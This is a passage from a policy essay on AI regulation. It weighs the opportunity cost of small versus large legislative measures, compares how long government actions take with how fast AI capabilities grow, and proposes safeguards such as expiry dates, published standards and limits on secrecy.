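Suppose a legislative committee can spend 40 days a year on AI. Each of 20 small measures takes two days and brings one unit of benefit, while one large measure takes 30 days and brings 60 units.

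| Plan | Days | Benefit |
|---|---|---|
| All 20 small measures | 40 | 20 |
| The large measure and five small ones | 40 | 65 |

Each small measure takes only 5% of the committee's time, so its effect on other work looks negligible when considered alone. But two days spent on the large measure produce four units of benefit on average, so the committee loses 45 units of benefit by passing all 20 small measures.

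The large measure might fail, though. The 30 days it needs could instead produce 15 small measures, worth 15 units. If a failed attempt achieves nothing, the committee should try the large measure only if it has more than a one-in-four chance of passing. An advocate who says small measures are a distraction therefore has to show that the large one could plausibly become law.

CAISI is already far too small for the work the administration has assigned it, and the Institute for Progress also wants it to lead research on verification and place officials inside AI companies. Both ideas are sensible, but without more staff they would take people away from testing models.

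Measures crowd each other out less when they need different people. A pandemic warning system, for example, would mainly occupy health officials, who wouldn't otherwise be testing AI models. One bill can also include several measures, as the FRONTIER Act does. Hiring specialists eventually makes more staff time available for other work.

### Laws that take longer than the technology

Amodei worries that even the steps governments are now taking are at least a year behind AI. The table shows how long some government actions took and how much AI would improve in that time if the length of software tasks it can complete doubled every seven months.

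| Action | Example | Time taken | Growth in task length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Using an existing power | Withdrawal of Fable 5 and Mythos 5, June 2026 | Hours | Almost none |
| Filling a post | Average US federal hire | About 100 days | 1.4 times |
| Creating a body without a new law | Britain's AI Safety Institute, which grew out of a taskforce announced in April 2023 | About 6 months | 1.8 times |
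| Creating an agency by law | US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, 2010–11 | 1 year from law to opening | 3.3 times |
| Passing a state law | California, from its vetoed 2024 bill to SB 53 taking effect | 23 months | About 10 times |
| Passing an EU law | AI Act, from proposal to the first duties on general-purpose models | Over 4 years | About 160 times |

Hacking ability spread faster in 2026 than most of these measures can be put in place. A freely available Chinese model took about five months to roughly match Mythos 5. An agency could have filled a vacancy in that time, but the FRONTIER Act did not get out of committee.

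These delays are a good reason to hire people and write rules before anyone urgently needs them. Legislators can also let officials set the details that will go out of date fastest. Anthropic suggests that an agency should review at least once a year which developers the rules cover.

The order to Anthropic shows that a government can act very quickly when it already has the power to do so. Rozenshtein argues that if the federal government is going to switch frontier models on and off, Congress has to provide proper standards and a defined process. Granting narrow powers in advance would reduce delay but give a later government more powers to misuse, and no design avoids this conflict entirely.

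If AI research became largely automated, even a prepared government might have too little time to decide anything. Monitoring would then be much less useful. Patched software, stocks of respirators and a standing ban on AI launching nuclear weapons would still help, because they don't depend on a decision during the crisis.

### Which objections are decisive?

Someone who thinks a catastrophe is likely within a few years, and that strict rules would prevent it, should reject a programme of only cheap measures. Bullock accepts that his approach does not go far enough for such a person, but says it still improves on the status quo. This holds unless the cheap measures make strict rules less likely.

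For everyone else, these objections limit the approach without defeating it. They suggest several safeguards:

- **Expiry dates.** A new power over companies or data should lapse after a few years unless the legislature renews it. Emergency orders need much shorter limits.
- **Published standards.** The law should say what evidence justifies using a power, and officials should have to apply the same test to every company with a similar model.
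- **Short-lived secrecy.** The phone-records programme stayed secret for seven years, and the Commerce Department sent its order to Anthropic in a confidential letter. Officials should have to publish such orders within weeks, with sensitive details removed, and show the full text to legislators at once.
- **No weak pre-emption.** A federal law should not override a stricter state law on catastrophic risk unless it offers at least as much protection.
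- **Dates for decisions.** Each programme that gathers evidence should have a date by which officials must say what they will do with the results. If they decide to wait, they should say what evidence would change their minds.
- **A budget for staff time.** An agency that takes on a new task should say who will do it and what those people will stop doing.
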